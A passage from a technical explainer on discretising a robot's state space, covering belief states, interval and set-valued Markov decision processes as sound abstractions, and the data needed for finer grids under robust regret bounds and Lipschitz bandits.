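The robot can recover the Markov property by treating its belief, the posterior distribution over positions, as the state. Bayes' rule gives the next belief from the current belief, the action and the new reading, so earlier readings add no information. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2014) prove in *Near Optimality of Quantized Policies in Stochastic Control Under Weak Continuity Conditions* that rounding the actions causes little loss in problems of this form. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) obtains nearly optimal policies for partially observed diffusions after rounding the actions, beliefs and readings.

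This method replaces the bins with a continuum of beliefs. Rounding every probability to a multiple of 0.01 leaves about 4 trillion possible beliefs over ten bins.

### Bins with sets of probabilities

A designer can also keep the coarse bins and use ranges of probabilities, since the bins do not determine exact ones. An *interval Markov decision process* specifies, for each current bin and action, the lowest and highest probability of moving to each next bin. Each interval has to include the probabilities for every position in the current bin. In the robot's last bin of width 0.1, for example, the interval for falling after "forward" is [0,1].

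These intervals cover the rounded process even though it is not Markov. After any history, the true probability of falling is an average over the positions where the robot might be, and an interval that contains the probability of falling from each position also contains their average. So a model with sets of probabilities can be true even when no Markov model with exact probabilities on the same bins is true.

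To plan with intervals, the robot works backwards from the last step and assumes the worst permitted probabilities at each one. A policy does at least as well in the real world as this calculation predicts, because the real probabilities are always among the permitted ones. Engineers call a finite model with this property a sound abstraction. In the example, the robot stops in any bin where "forward" might be fatal, so it never falls, whatever the resolution.

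The guarantee may be much lower than the reward the robot actually earns. With bins of width 0.1, a forward step may leave the robot in its current bin or take it to the next one. The intervals allow an adversary to keep the robot in its current bin at every step, so we can't use them to guarantee that it ever leaves its first bin. In reality, the robot leaves every bin except the last after at most two steps.

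Bins narrower than a step prevent this, but the adversary can still choose a new position within the bin at each step. With an 8-bit sensor, these choices can shift the robot by 0.07 over 18 steps, more than the length of a step. The model therefore guarantees a long-run reward of only 0.5 per step, although a robot that moves forward whenever doing so is certain to be safe earns 0.68 on average. With a 16-bit sensor, the shifts add up to less than 0.0003, and the average guarantee is about 0.70, almost the same as with an exact sensor.

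Intervals also bound the probability of each next bin separately, which can exaggerate a risk. Suppose a wheel slips with probability 0.1, and the robot then lands in one of two bins beyond the edge, depending on its exact starting position. Each bin's probability has the interval [0, 0.1]. The worst case assigns 0.1 to both, so the calculated risk is 0.2 instead of 0.1. Over ten such steps, the guaranteed chance of survival is 11%, while the true chance is 35%.

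*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) avoids this error with set-valued models. In these models, a group of bins has a fixed probability, here 0.1, and the adversary can choose only within the group. The paper proves that, for the same bins, the guarantees are tighter than with intervals. Planning is also faster because it needs no linear programming.

If the designer does not know how the robot moves, the intervals have to come from data. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) presents an algorithm that needs only noisy observations of states and actions, and also works with a simulator whose code is unavailable. Other methods assume a limit on how fast the motion changes from one position to the next, and widen the intervals accordingly. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes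 that this widening can add transitions that never occur in the data. The robot may then avoid safe positions near an edge. If the edge's location is also unknown, the assumed limit may be wrong, and data from the safe side can't correct it.

### How much data a finer grid needs

A robot that has to learn the sets of probabilities may need far more data on a finer grid. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies how to learn such sets when there are finitely many states. At each step, nature chooses a distribution from the set for the current state and action, and its choice may depend on the whole history. The rounded robot fits this description. Regret is the highest worst-case total reward under the true sets minus the reward the robot earns.

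Let H be the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. If the total reward in an episode is suitably bounded by 1, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has a regret of order

H√(S³AT),

ignoring logarithms. The average regret per episode is then of order H√(S³A/T), so T has to grow like S³ to keep it constant. In three dimensions, halving the width of the bins multiplies S by 8 and the number of episodes by 512.

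This is an upper bound, so learning may need fewer episodes. An earlier bound that Appel and Kosoy cite is of order H²(SAT²)^⅓, so halving the bin width in three dimensions multiplies the number of episodes by only 8. But reducing the average regret by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many episodes under the earlier bound, compared with 100 times as many under Appel and Kosoy's. Suppose a robot has 256 bins, 3 actions and 20 steps per episode, with a reward of at most 1/20 per step. For an average regret of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's formula gives 2 × 10¹² episodes and the earlier one gives 6 × 10⁹. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match its dependence on T.

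Neither bound applies to a robot that cannot start again after a fall. Both are for settings where every episode starts afresh, so a fall loses at most one episode's reward.

Learning over a continuum takes a lot of data even without states or sets of probabilities. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses a point in a d-dimensional space of actions, such as a steering angle and a speed. It receives a noisy reward whose average changes gradually with the point, and its choice has no later consequences. This is a *Lipschitz bandit* problem. If the robot divides the space into bins of width δ, it has about δ^(−d) options, and finding a good one adds a regret of about √(δ^(−d)T) over T choices. Rounding adds about another δT. The two terms are equal when δ = T^(−1/(d+2)), which makes the total regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

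If rounding adds regret proportional to δ in each episode, balancing Appel and Kosoy's bound in the same way gives T^((3d+1)/(3d+2)). The table shows the factor by which the number of rounds or episodes must grow to halve the average regret.

| Dimensions | Lipschitz bandit | Robust process, Appel and Kosoy's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 32 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 4.3 billion |

*Adaptive binning* can need much less data because it splits only the bins that matter. Suppose the average reward in the bandit problem falls steadily in every direction from a single best point. Then, at any bin width, only a limited number of bins near that point are worth splitting, and the regret is of order √T in any fixed dimension, ignoring logarithms. Adaptive binning helps much less if large regions are almost equally good. Biçer and colleagues discuss an earlier method that refines the most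 relevant bins of a decision process, and object that refining bins locally does not generally produce the best set of bins overall.

For the robot on the track, only the bin that contains 0.92 has to be very narrow. If the designer starts with 30 equal bins and repeatedly halves the one that contains 0.92, then after 20 splits that bin is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ wide and there are only 50 bins in total. An equally fine uniform grid would have about 31 million bins, and S³ would be 3 × 10²² instead of 125,000. But the designer has to know which half to split next. A robot that finds this out by trial and error may fall at the first split, so it needs a map or a mentor.

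Appel and Kosoy argue that an exact Markov model of the real world "would have an astronomically large state space". For instance, ten objects in a room, each with three 8-bit coordinates, have about 2 × 10⁷² possible arrangements, not counting their speeds. With that many states, a guarantee that contains S³ is useless. An exact continuous model would be no easier to learn, so the remark is not an argument for continuous observations.

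Appel and Kosoy conclude that a model should leave some probabilities unspecified. A household robot could use exact probabilities for its own movements and sets of probabilities for people's behaviour. If several such models are true, low regret against all of them means that the robot's average reward is close to or above the highest of their worst-case values. But Appel and Kosoy's bound for decision processes still grows with the number of states in the model, so the model has to be coarse, and coarse bins near a staircase have wide sets of probabilities.
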